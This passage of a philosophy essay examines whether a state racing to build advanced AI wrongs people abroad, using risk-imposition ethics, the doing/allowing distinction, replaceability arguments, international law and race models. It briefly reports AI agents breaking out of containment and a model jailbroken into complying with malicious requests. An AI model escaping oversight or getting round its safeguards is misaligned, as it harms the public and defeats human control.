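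The most plausible of the three views is that imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them. On this view, if A races and nothing goes wrong, people abroad have a complaint even though A has not harmed them. But anyone who holds this view needs a way to distinguish Russian roulette from the ordinary risks that everyone imposes on everyone else.

### How small a risk must be

A right against every risk would rule out making toast, which carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Limiting the right to risks above a certain size would avoid this, but Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives two reasons why such a limit fails. For one, suppose the limit is 1 in 500,000, and a shooter picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers in each gun, the risk is 1 in 600,000, which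 is under the limit, but she still may not fire at someone for fun.

In his other case, a man has toxic waste to get rid of. If he tips it into a pond he shares with his neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned. If he tips it into a river, each of the million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. A limit on the risk to any one person, set between those two figures, would allow the river but not the pond, even though the chance that somebody downstream is poisoned is about 63%.

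Racing spreads its risk even more widely. If about eight billion people live outside A, a million expected deaths among them means a risk of about 1 in 8,000 for each person. That is below a limit of 1 in 1,000, so under that limit A would violate nobody's right by racing, even though it would be risking 100 million lives.

Some philosophers have suggested that roulette is wrong because the shooter intends to put her victim at risk, while nobody makes toast for that reason. Smith replies with a shooter who plays only because someone has promised her a slice of toast. She has no wish to endanger anyone, but her conduct is hardly any better. So it is not enough for A to say that it never wanted to put foreigners at risk. Its better defence is that its reason for imposing the risk is far weightier than hers.

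Smith proposes asking how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable. It isn't strange for a loaded revolver to fire, but something must have gone badly wrong if the toaster kills the neighbour. Smith did not write about AI, but his idea suggests that racing becomes harder to excuse as escapes become more ordinary. After OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026, a developer that skips its tests can hardly call another breakout abnormal, although one that killed millions of people would still be unprecedented.

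### An argument for doing nothing

The more strictly morality forbids people to risk doing harm, the fewer actions it permits. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses this as an objection to the whole idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk. She slightly delays other drivers, and some of them are going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child will grow up to drive, delay other people and have children of her own. Over the centuries, the trip will cause many fatal accidents and prevent about as many others.

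MacAskill and Mogensen use a pair of enchanted dice to argue that the lives saved do not cancel out the deaths. Someone gets a dollar for rolling the dice. If she rolls less than the average, a life is saved, but if she rolls the average or more, somebody dies. Most people who think that doing harm is especially bad would say that she must not roll, because a chance of saving one person does not make up for a chance of killing another.

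The same reasoning applies to the trip for milk. Suppose it will cause n deaths and prevent n others. If each death she causes has weight w and each life she saves has weight 1, the harm outweighs the good by (w − 1)n. If w is 2 and n is 1,000, buying milk is as bad as letting a thousand people die. If she stays at home, she merely allows the deaths that follow. Nearly everything people do has effects like these, so it seems they should do as little as possible.

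The woman cannot know who will die, or when, but she can know that somebody almost certainly will, so she cannot plead that the deaths were unforeseeable. Nor can she excuse herself by saying that they are other people's doing. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator has no such excuse. A long and tangled chain of causes does not excuse her either. Someone who presses a magician's button, setting off millions of hidden mechanisms that leave a man in the front row dead, has still killed him.

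MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way to avoid the conclusion that everyday actions are wrong is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. An action could then be permissible if it were likely enough to do enormous good later. Few people live by such a duty or think they must. If there were no other way to avoid the conclusion, a supporter of racing could object that the principle used to rule out racing also rules out buying milk.

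### Swapping one rock for another

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, offers an easier solution. Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall onto the traffic. In a second case, a rock is already there, and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment, so it may hit a different car. If the rock Ann placed kills a driver, she has done harm in either case. But the swap put no driver in more danger, and Unruh thinks the reason against doing harm is much weaker in that case.

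Like the swap, the trip to the supermarket does not raise the risk of early death for anyone alive in two hundred years, because it is as likely to prevent that person's early death as to cause it. Unruh compares the trip to the choice of an officer running a mass vaccination. Some of the vials in her store are contaminated and will cause the disease. A second store has the same problem but is slightly more convenient. If she switches stores, different people will fall ill, but everyone's risk stays the same, and she seems free to switch.

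In her later paper, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh proposes that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the action does not increase anyone's prior risk of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly summarizes her view as the reverse, that doing harm is harder to justify *only* when nobody's risk increases, which would excuse Ann for putting the first rock on the rail.

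Unruh's reply does not excuse racing. She was writing about remote effects that nobody can predict, and she set foreseeable dangers aside. Critics of racing can say in advance which dangers they fear and why cutting safety tests makes them more likely. Nobody thinks that skipping a test is as likely to prevent an escape as to cause one. A is therefore putting a rock on the rail, unless B had already put one there, which would need separate evidence. Racing will also change who is born centuries from now, but nobody can predict the effects of that, so A can ignore them, as the woman can when she buys her milk.

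Driving also carries foreseeable risks, such as hitting a pedestrian. Unruh builds on Woollard's idea that people's bodies and belongings are theirs to use. A ban on every risk would leave them almost no use of either, since they could not even cook. So they may impose a risk if it is small enough and if giving up that kind of activity would be a real burden. A man who enjoys dropping stones from his balcony fails the second condition, because he can easily find another hobby. Giving up the race might be a heavy burden for A, but a 1% chance of killing 100 million people is not a small risk. A state's freedom to build AI also matters much less to anyone than the freedom to use their own body.

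### Medicines for the people at risk

A might say that foreigners stand to gain from its speed. If AI finds cures sooner, the farmer whose life A endangers may be more likely to reach old age than if A had held back.

MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case, adapted from Frances Kamm, that suggests this is not enough. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with an AI on board. When the ambulance is rushing patients to hospital, the AI will not let it stop for a person in the road if stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Most people still think it would be wrong for the town to buy it.

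The case is a problem for Unruh because the purchase seems to raise nobody's risk of death. She replies that each particular harm matters separately, and that a harm remains a harm even if the victim gets something in return. A company whose product raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another still has to answer for the first. But if a town's new ambulance would otherwise cause more crashes, and the town trains its drivers well enough to prevent that increase, the town has nothing to answer for.

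On this view, medicines do not cancel the risk of an escape. A would do better to reduce the same danger, for instance by giving its safety methods to laboratories abroad. But Unruh's distinction is hard to draw precisely. Since both cancers may kill, a woman who wants to live may not care which one she avoids.

Even if new medicines do not cancel the risk, the lives they save still count in favour of racing. Let G be the number of foreigners who would die because restraint delayed those medicines by two years. If a life saved has weight 1, racing is justified when C + G is greater than wF. With C at 1.5 million, F at one million and w at 2, G must be more than 500,000. About 60 million people die in the world each year, so 500,000 is less than half of one per cent of the deaths in two years, and fast progress in medicine might well prevent that many.

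But a weight of 2 is probably too low here. Most people think a driver may not run over one person to save five, which suggests a weight of more than 5. If w is 6, G must be more than 4.5 million, or nearly 4% of all deaths over the two years. A would also need evidence that the medicines will reach people in poor countries, and that racing is necessary to get most of them, since many medical uses of AI may not need the most dangerous systems.

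Consent can make it permissible to impose a risk. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 1% chance of killing the patient if the patient agrees to it. But a surgeon who operates on a hospital visitor without his consent wrongs him, even if he needed the operation, it goes well, and he would have been sensible to agree. Doctors do treat unconscious patients without asking, but only because they cannot ask. A can ask foreign governments, and if it chooses not to, it can hardly claim to know what their citizens would say.

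Still, no state could run an airline or a power station if it needed permission from everyone it might endanger. People put up with such risks partly because they impose similar ones on others. Canada and the United States, for example, both run power stations that may endanger people in the other country. Countries that build no advanced AI don't impose comparable risks on A, so they have more reason to expect A to ask their permission. But if each of them had a veto, one government could stop a project that everyone else wanted.

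### Risk across borders in international law

International law gives neighbours a right to be warned and consulted, but no veto. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities. They cover lawful activities that might cause significant physical harm in another country, including those with a low probability of disaster and those with a high probability of lesser harm. A state must assess the risk before it authorises the activity, then notify and consult the states likely to be harmed. If they cannot agree, it may still go ahead, but it must take their interests into account. Under the articles, states should also weigh the activity's benefits against the possible harm, so a state developing AI may cite benefits such as new medicines.

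The articles never became a treaty, though they draw on older customary rules, such as the one on fumes that Goodin cited. They also apply only to harm caused through physical consequences. They were written with dams and chemical plants in mind, and lawyers could argue about whether they cover software that shuts down a foreign hospital.

The state's main duty under these rules is one of *due diligence*, which means taking the care that the danger calls for. The duty concerns conduct rather than results, so a state that takes proper care has not broken it if an accident happens anyway. A state can also break the law through carelessness that hurts no one. In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing its environmental effects, even though Nicaragua had not proved that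 the road did it any significant harm. The law here is close to the view that people can wrong each other by imposing risks even if no harm results.

The same court gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of care is stringent because the threat is so serious. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies that emit greenhouse gases. The opinion is not binding and does not concern AI, but under an analogous rule A could not excuse itself by saying that its companies do the racing. The rule would not settle whether A does harm or allows it, because A would be responsible for its own lack of care.

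*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might wipe out humanity. It relies mainly on the right to life and on the *precautionary principle*, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious and irreversible harm. It relies less on the rules on cross-border harm. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires.

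If they are right, A must regulate its AI companies. But they present the duty as a positive one, to protect people's lives, and A has the same duty to its own citizens, whom B might attack. Conquest by a rival with better AI is also an uncertain and possibly irreversible harm, so A's government could cite the precautionary principle in favour of racing. The rules on harm across borders are more useful to a critic of racing, because they limit what a state may do to other countries while it pursues its own safety.

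## The argument that a rival would build it anyway

A supporter of racing may admit that A's system would endanger people abroad, but argue that those people would face the same danger without it because B would build one just like it. *Replaceability* holds when someone else would bring about the same harm if the agent did not. Supporters of racing can use it against premise 1, that racing does harm to foreigners.

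8. If A holds back, B will build the same dangerous system.
9. So racing leaves nobody abroad worse off than they would otherwise be.
10. A state does harm to people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise be.

Therefore racing does no harm to people abroad.

Premise 8 is a prediction about B, while premise 10 is a claim about what doing harm is. The argument needs both.

### Someone waiting to do the same

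Premise 10 relies on a *counterfactual* test, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such tests. In the simplest, we consider whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. If a woman holds a man's head under water, he would have lived without her, but if she only watches him drown, he would have died anyway.

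The philosopher Shelly Kagan found a case in which this test gives the wrong answer. A prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat, so the test implies that the king killed him, when in fact the king only let him die. A supporter of racing can accept this counterexample, because premise 10 implies only that leaving somebody worse off is necessary for doing harm, not that it is sufficient.

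Frances Howard-Snyder's examples are more damaging to premise 10. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. The prisoner is no worse off than if Franz had stayed at home, so premise 10 implies that Franz did him no harm, which is absurd. If Hans had been on duty and Franz had been ready to replace him, premise 10 would have implied that Hans did no harm either. Similarly, if A and B are both determined to build a dangerous system, premise 10 implies that neither does harm by building it, because the other would have built it anyway.

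Howard-Snyder gave another example against Jonathan Bennett's test, which counts how many of an agent's options would have avoided the harm. An assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Since Victor would have died whatever else Sassan was likely to do, Bennett's test implies that Sassan merely let him die.

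Bennett replied that we need to explain why Victor died when he did, since Victor would have lived slightly longer under most of Sassan's other options. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same instant. It doesn't help to point out that Victor died from Sassan's bullet and not Baxter's. Baxter might instead have a switch that would fire Sassan's gun if Sassan didn't, and Sassan still shoots Victor dead in every version.

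Frances Kamm thinks that what would have happened without the agent is normally the right baseline for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, but she makes an exception for overdetermined harms, which have more than one sufficient cause. Bennett warned against inferring too much from a world without the agent. Franz is not to blame for the prisoner's death in a world without him, but this does not excuse him in the world where he is present.

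Premise 10 is therefore false. If A's laboratory releases a system that shuts down the ventilators in a foreign hospital, A has killed the patients, even if B's laboratory was about to release one that would have done the same.

### The chemist and the captives

Replaceability may still affect whether A should race. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who struggles to find work. He could get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what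 other people do.

Glover (2003) discussed the same excuse in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay. He noted that people also used it to defend British arms sales to South Africa. If it were a good excuse, it would cover almost any crime, because someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But Glover thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their results, as he was inclined to. He didn't think it helped to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be safer if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had disarmed.

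Glover's own answer was to look for side effects. A scientist who turns down the job can do more useful research. By refusing on principle, he may make weapons work a little less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects, which Glover called *spirals*, reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Williams doubted that George's choice would influence anyone, because it was too private. But a state's AI policy is public, and its rival is likely to study it closely, so side effects matter much more for A than for George.

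Glover's reasoning implies that the scientist may take the job when there are no important side effects. The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn held that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objected that people who keep their own hands clean often do so at somebody else's expense. A supporter of racing could say the same of a government that leaves the dangerous work to B. But the objection assumes that the ban on doing harm exists to keep the agent's conscience clear. If the ban exists for the victims' sake, as Woollard thinks, foreigners have a claim against A not to be killed by it, and they keep that claim even though B is willing to kill them.

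Another of Williams's cases suggests that replaceability can still make harm easier to justify. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept. Williams denied only that it was obvious Jim should shoot. Shooting would be much harder to defend if Jim had to kill a passer-by whom Pedro did not intend to kill.

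Jim still kills a man, even though Pedro's readiness to shoot makes the killing easier to justify. The argument from replaceability conflates whether someone does harm with how much it takes to justify the harm.

Howard-Snyder thought that Hans's readiness did not make what Franz did any less wrong. This is compatible with the judgement about Jim, because Franz had no good reason to torture the prisoner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn made a similar point about the police, who may enter someone's home for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen in doing so. If they break in for no good reason, they act at least as badly as a burglar. Likewise, it may take less to justify a harm that would have happened anyway, but someone who causes such a harm without justification may be just as much to blame.

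The earlier comparison of expected deaths can also account for replaceability. Let R be the expected deaths abroad that A prevents by building its system in place of B's. R is added to C, like the lives that new medicines might save, so racing is justified when C + R is greater than wF. Suppose A's system exactly replaces B's, so that R and F are both one million, while C is 1.5 million. If w is 2, A should race, because 2.5 million is greater than 2 million. If w is 6, A should hold back, because 2.5 million is less than 6 million. A government that gives only modest extra weight to doing harm can therefore admit that racing does harm and still race because B would have done the same harm.

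Even that formula may be too strict. If A's system simply replaced B's, like the rock Ann swaps in Unruh's motorway bridge example, A might need little or no extra justification for the harm it did. The case for racing then depends on whether A's system would replace B's.

### Two rocks on the rail

Ann takes the old rock away, but A's system would not remove B's. A state determined to build advanced AI may not stop just because its rival has built it first. So premise 9 doesn't follow from premise 8. Even if B is certain to build a dangerous system, A can leave people worse off by building another.

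Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people abroad and a second one would add no deaths. If A holds back for two years, its system has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and B's has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.998 × 0.99), or about 1.2%. If A races, its risk rises to 1%, so the total is about 2% even if B changes nothing. If A's speed also frightens B into skipping tests, and B's risk rises to 1.5%, the total is about 2.5%. Racing therefore raises expected deaths abroad from 1.2 million to between 2 and 2.5 million, even though B builds a dangerous system in all three cases.

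Racing would also bring the danger forward. Baxter could shoot Victor at the same instant as Sassan, but B is about a year behind A. If A held back, other countries would have about a year longer to protect their hospitals and power grids, and researchers would have that time to look for ways of controlling AI.

A might reply that its system adds little to the existing danger. Glover answered this kind of excuse with an example in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover thought that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even when it is spread across all the villagers. Similarly, if A raises the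 chance of a catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 100,000 expected deaths.

### Whether B's choice depends on A's

Premise 8 also assumes that A cannot influence what B does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny this. They begin with the payoffs a supporter of racing would expect, then adjust them in three steps. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. The order of the numbers in each row matters more than their size.

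| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts that the winner could dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the usual argument for racing, A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the payoffs include the benefits of cooperation, A does better by holding back if B does too, because it gets 5 rather than 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

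Even with these changes, someone who is sure that B will race can still argue that A should race too, because A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what A should do in that case, partly because losing control of AI might be much worse than losing to B, which would make racing less attractive than the table suggests. But they think that no state is certain to race, and that B is less likely to do so if A holds back. If A races, B's leaders may decide that they have no choice but to race, or that an agreement is impossible. If A holds back, it can still try to slow B down with mutually verifiable agreements, economic sanctions or perhaps the threat of sabotage.

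They wrote in 2025, when they thought the race had not begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. That is less reassuring now that the Speaker of the US House has rejected a moratorium for fear of China. And in the case of A and B, B has already refused a treaty.

But a rival that would build advanced AI anyway may still build it faster or slower depending on what the other state does. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's case for keeping an American lead over China, argues that Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly by smuggling in American chips, using them in foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American models. If so, faster American progress gives Chinese companies better models to copy. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a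 lead of one to two years by stopping these practices. A government that accepts this can hardly claim that its actions don't affect how soon its rival builds advanced AI.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Even if B is certain to race, A may do better by pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert, Dung and colleagues, models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing to build AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. If a state that raced wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model assigns no such risk to a win by a state that paused. The leading state is more likely to win, but racing improves either state's chances against a rival that pauses.

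Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0, and a catastrophe −K. Suppose also that neither state is ahead and both are fairly sure what it takes to build the technology. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. The model's formulas imply that a state that races while the other pauses has about an 82% chance of winning, which is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15K). Racing is therefore worth more than pausing only if K is below about 1.6.

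If K, the badness of a catastrophe relative to the goodness of victory, is below 1.6, both states race. If K is between 1.6 and about 9, each does best to copy the other, and both will pause if they trust each other enough. If K is above 9, each does best to pause even if the other races. These limits are lower when defeat is less terrible, falling to about 0.8 and 6 if a safe defeat is worth 0.3.

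A has a lead, which changes the result. Suppose it has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If K is between about 1.4 and 3.6, B does best to race even if A pauses, and A does best to pause even if B races. Pausing lowers A's chance of winning to about 62%, but also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. A might therefore have a selfish reason to pause even if Premise 8 is true.

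This depends on some generous assumptions. A state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" in the model is more like slow, careful development than a halt. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one state wins, although they acknowledge that the loser might still build a dangerous system. On the other hand, the model includes only a state's own losses. If A also cared about deaths abroad, K would be higher and A would have reason to pause in more cases.

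### If A's system would be safer

Replaceability is a better argument for racing if B's system would be more dangerous than A's. In the longer version of George's story quoted in *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas*, the older chemist offers to help George partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him. A could likewise say that it is racing to keep advanced AI out of worse hands.

Anthropic gives some evidence for this. In 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese AI companies published any safety test results. When testers at a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. Chinese companies also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove any safeguards. Anthropic adds that China's government already uses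 AI for surveillance and repression in Xinjiang, and would do more of this with better systems.

Anthropic competes with these companies, but the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The difference is better evidence about misuse than about escape, because a model that refuses to help criminals may still break out of a test environment. The agents that broke out in July 2026 belonged to an American company. Anthropic itself warns that a close race would pressure companies in both countries to release models without proper safety measures.

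Even so, suppose that B's system would cause three million expected deaths abroad and A's only one million, and that A could prevent B from building its system by building its own first. R is then three million. With C at 1.5 million, C + R is 4.5 million, so A should race unless w is at least 4.5. But A would have to stop B, not just finish first, because if B built its system anyway, A's would only add to the danger.

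Even if A did stop B, A would still be doing harm if its own system killed people. A sober passenger might take the wheel of a coach to keep a drunk man from driving it through a crowded town. If she loses control and hits a pedestrian, she has harmed that person, even though they were safer with her driving. She may well have been justified in taking the wheel, but she could not justify speeding by pointing out that the drunk man would have driven faster.

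The comparison with B is therefore a better argument for leading than for racing, because the more caution A gives up for speed, the less its system differs from B's. Amodei's proposal that democracies use their lead to improve safety fits the argument better than going as fast as possible. A would also owe help and compensation to the victims of its system, just as the passenger must stop and help the pedestrian she hit. A state that had merely failed to protect those victims might not owe them this.

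## Whether restraint merely allows harm to compatriots

Even if racing does harm abroad, a supporter of racing can attack premise 2, that A only allows harm to its own people when it holds back. If restraint also does harm, or something close to it, A's citizens have about as strong a complaint as the foreigners whom racing would endanger. Whether restraint does harm depends on how A holds back. Suppose that B would use its lead to harm A's people, and that faster development in A would have protected them.

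### Four ways of holding back

A's parliament might vote down a plan for a laboratory to build AI defences for the power grid. A might end a programme that already protects citizens, such as an AI system that spots B's attacks on hospital computers. A might forbid private companies to continue their AI work. Or A might give B some of its chips or knowledge, perhaps to convince B that it has nothing to fear. Such a gift is a form of restraint only if it slows A down, as it would if A's own laboratories could have used the chips.

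Voting down the laboratory is the clearest case of allowing harm. The vote doesn't reduce the citizens' protection, so A resembles someone who doesn't throw a rope to a drowning person. A's special duty to its citizens makes the failure more serious, as a lifeguard's duty would, but A still allows the harm rather than doing it.

Giving B chips is at the other extreme. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, held that a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship contributes to harm if the regime uses them to terrorise its people, and that knowingly supplying the means is a particularly bad way to contribute. A likewise contributes to harm if it knows that B will use the chips against A's citizens, even though B would carry out the attack. Premise 2 is then false, because A has done more than fail to protect its people. But few advocates of restraint want to arm a rival,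 and Amodei's plan would tighten controls on chip exports.

If A merely stopped enforcing those controls, it would be less clear whether A was doing harm or allowing it. A would not have given B anything, but it would have removed a barrier between B and the chips. Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier does harm or allows it, and the same disagreement applies to closing a protective programme or banning companies' work.

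### When someone removes a barrier

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the answers to whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing or allowing harm into four groups. Quinn and Bennett held that people who remove a barrier always do harm, because the harm comes about through something they do. Samuel Rickless, following Foot, holds that they always allow it, because they only let an existing danger run its course. McMahan and Woollard think it depends on the barrier. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Barry and Gerhard Øverland put these cases in a third category, separate from doing and allowing.

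Removing a barrier against harm does not always seem to count as doing harm. Suppose a woman has given her accountant full power to act for her. She learns that he has misunderstood her and is about to sign away a tenth of her income to save lives in a poor village, and she phones to stop him. She has acted, but she seems only to let the villagers die, just as she would have if the accountant had never thought of donating. In *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?*, Carlsmith pointed out that saying she kills them has an odd consequence. People would need to be careful about setting up regular donations, because cancelling one would be more serious than never having given. A government would likewise have a reason not to start protecting its citizens in case it later had to stop.

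It is equally hard to believe that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. An enemy who drags a firefighter's net from under a falling man seems to kill him. So does someone who pulls the lever on a gallows while an innocent man stands on the trapdoor with a noose round his neck, though the lever only removes the floor. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has observed that the trigger in many guns also works by removing a barrier.

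Rickless replies to each of the first two cases. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement about the net. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless would say that the passer-by only let the first man die. The gallows is different because nothing threatened the man until the lever moved, so whoever pulled it created the danger. Presumably he could say the same about guns.

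A government that bans AI work to protect people abroad is more like the passer-by than the enemy, so Rickless's view favours restraint. But many people will doubt that a passer-by may take a net that somebody else put there, especially if doing so would save only one person. The one-person case is the closer comparison when the stakes at home and abroad are similar.

### McMahan's three questions

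In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan tried to explain why some of these cases look like killing and others like letting die. He asked who provided the protection, whether it needs that person's continued support, and whether it is already working, the same three questions used earlier to distinguish a national testing law from a provincial one. Someone who removes protection merely allows harm if she provided it and it either still needs her support or is not yet working.

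The woman on the phone only allows the villagers to die, because the money is hers and has not yet reached them. If the firefighter moved his own net before the man landed in it, in order to catch five other people, he would only let the man die. McMahan also accepts that people can act as a team, so a second firefighter could move the net on the first one's behalf.

McMahan's questions are easy to apply to A, though he did not discuss AI. Suppose A built the system that guards its hospitals, and engineers must constantly maintain it. If A shuts it down, A merely allows the harm that follows, even though the system was already working. This holds even if an earlier government started the programme, since both governments act for the same state. But if A had fitted every hospital with a device that blocks attacks for decades without maintenance, it would do harm by sending officials to remove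 the devices.

A ban on companies is harder to describe as merely allowing harm. If the hospitals rely on a private company's system and A orders the company to switch it off, A is in the enemy's position. Most proposals for restraint would only stop companies from developing more powerful systems and would leave existing ones running. A is then more like someone who stops the firefighter on his way to the building. McMahan's test still seems to count against A, because withdrawing protection that is not yet working counts as allowing harm only if the person withdrawing it was also providing it.

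It is much less certain, though, that the companies were going to provide any protection. An advanced AI system does not protect anyone from a drone until somebody uses it to build a defence. If the companies would have spent the two years on better office software, the ban removes no barrier, and A merely fails to build one.

The gallows is a problem for McMahan too. If the hangman owns the trapdoor, his test may imply that the hangman only lets the man die, since he provides the floor and has to keep providing it. But owning it seems a poor excuse, because the hangman also arranged the danger the floor was protecting the man from. This is a reason to be wary of applying the test to a state that helped create the threat from its rival.

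### Whose protection it is

Woollard (2019) argues in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* that who has a claim to a barrier affects whether removing it does harm or merely allows it. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car will stop it unless Bob drives the car away. Bob merely allows Victor's death if the car is his own, but he does harm if it is Victor's, because people take for granted that others will leave alone the property that protects them. Woollard thinks that if Bob needs to get to hospital for a snakebite, he may take his own car but not Victor's.

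Barry replied that Bob enables harm in both cases, and that taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights and because Bob would give up less by leaving someone else's car where it is. So Barry and Woollard agree that taking Victor's car is worse, and much of their dispute is about what to call it.

When a state withdraws protection, it is hard to say whether that protection belonged to the state or to its citizens. Citizens' taxes paid for the national system that defends hospitals, which suggests that the system is theirs. But their taxes also pay for road repairs, and hardly anyone would say that a government that mends fewer roads has taken something from the drivers who crash. People have a stronger claim to the protection if the state encouraged them to depend on it. If A told its hospitals to scrap their own defences and join the national system, closing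 that system would leave them worse off than if A had never offered it.

Voters may also choose to give up the protection. If they elect a government that promised to pause, they resemble Victor telling Bob to take the car. But the government cannot use this justification for the voters who lost, or for children.

### Enabling as a third category

Barry and Øverland explain their third category, enabling harm, with three versions of a cart case. If Sue pushes the cart and it rolls downhill into Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she does not put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she takes away a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm, because she has acted but no complete physical process runs from her action to Bill's injury. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

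Their reason is that people who do or enable harm *give rise to cost*, meaning that the victim would have been all right if those people had not been around. Bill can say this of Sue if she removed the rock, but not if she merely failed to put one there.

A's citizens can make the same complaint about a ban, since the companies would have carried on if A's government had not been around. It is harder for them to make it about the hospital system, because the system would soon have stopped for lack of engineers if A's officials had all vanished. So although Barry and Øverland would probably say that A enables harm by switching the system off, their reason for treating enabling as worse than allowing hardly applies here.

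Their view also makes the method of closing a programme matter more than it should. A acts if it orders the system off, but if parliament fails to renew the budget, A may not have acted at all, and on this view it only allows the harm. The patients are equally exposed either way, so it would be strange if A could improve its moral position by letting the budget lapse instead of ordering the shutdown.

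Hanser calls the third category *preventing people from being saved*. He thinks this is normally no harder to justify than allowing harm, but that it is worse if the person withholding what the victims need does not own it. A does not own the companies' systems, so a ban would be harder for A to justify than closing its own programme.

Hall thinks the moral status of what he calls *denials of resources* depends largely on who has a right to the resource. He also argues that the rule against ordinary harming protects rights people have before there is any state, whereas the rules about denying resources do not. This gives A some room to defend a ban. If rights to computing power depend partly on a country's laws, as rights to keep explosives do, a legislature may be able to decide that no company has a right to build certain systems, though it could not likewise remove people's right not to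 be poisoned.

The table applies the views to two cases, one in which A closes a hospital system it runs and one in which A bans private work. In both cases, we assume that what A ends would have protected people from B.

| View | Closing the state's own system | Banning the companies' work |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Does harm | Does harm |
| Rickless | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| McMahan | Allows harm, if the system needs upkeep | Does harm |
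| Hanser | Prevents a rescue, but is no worse than allowing harm if the system is A's own | Prevents a rescue, and is worse than allowing harm |
| Hall | Denies a resource, and depends on whether citizens have a right to the system | Denies a resource, and depends on whether the companies had a right to continue |
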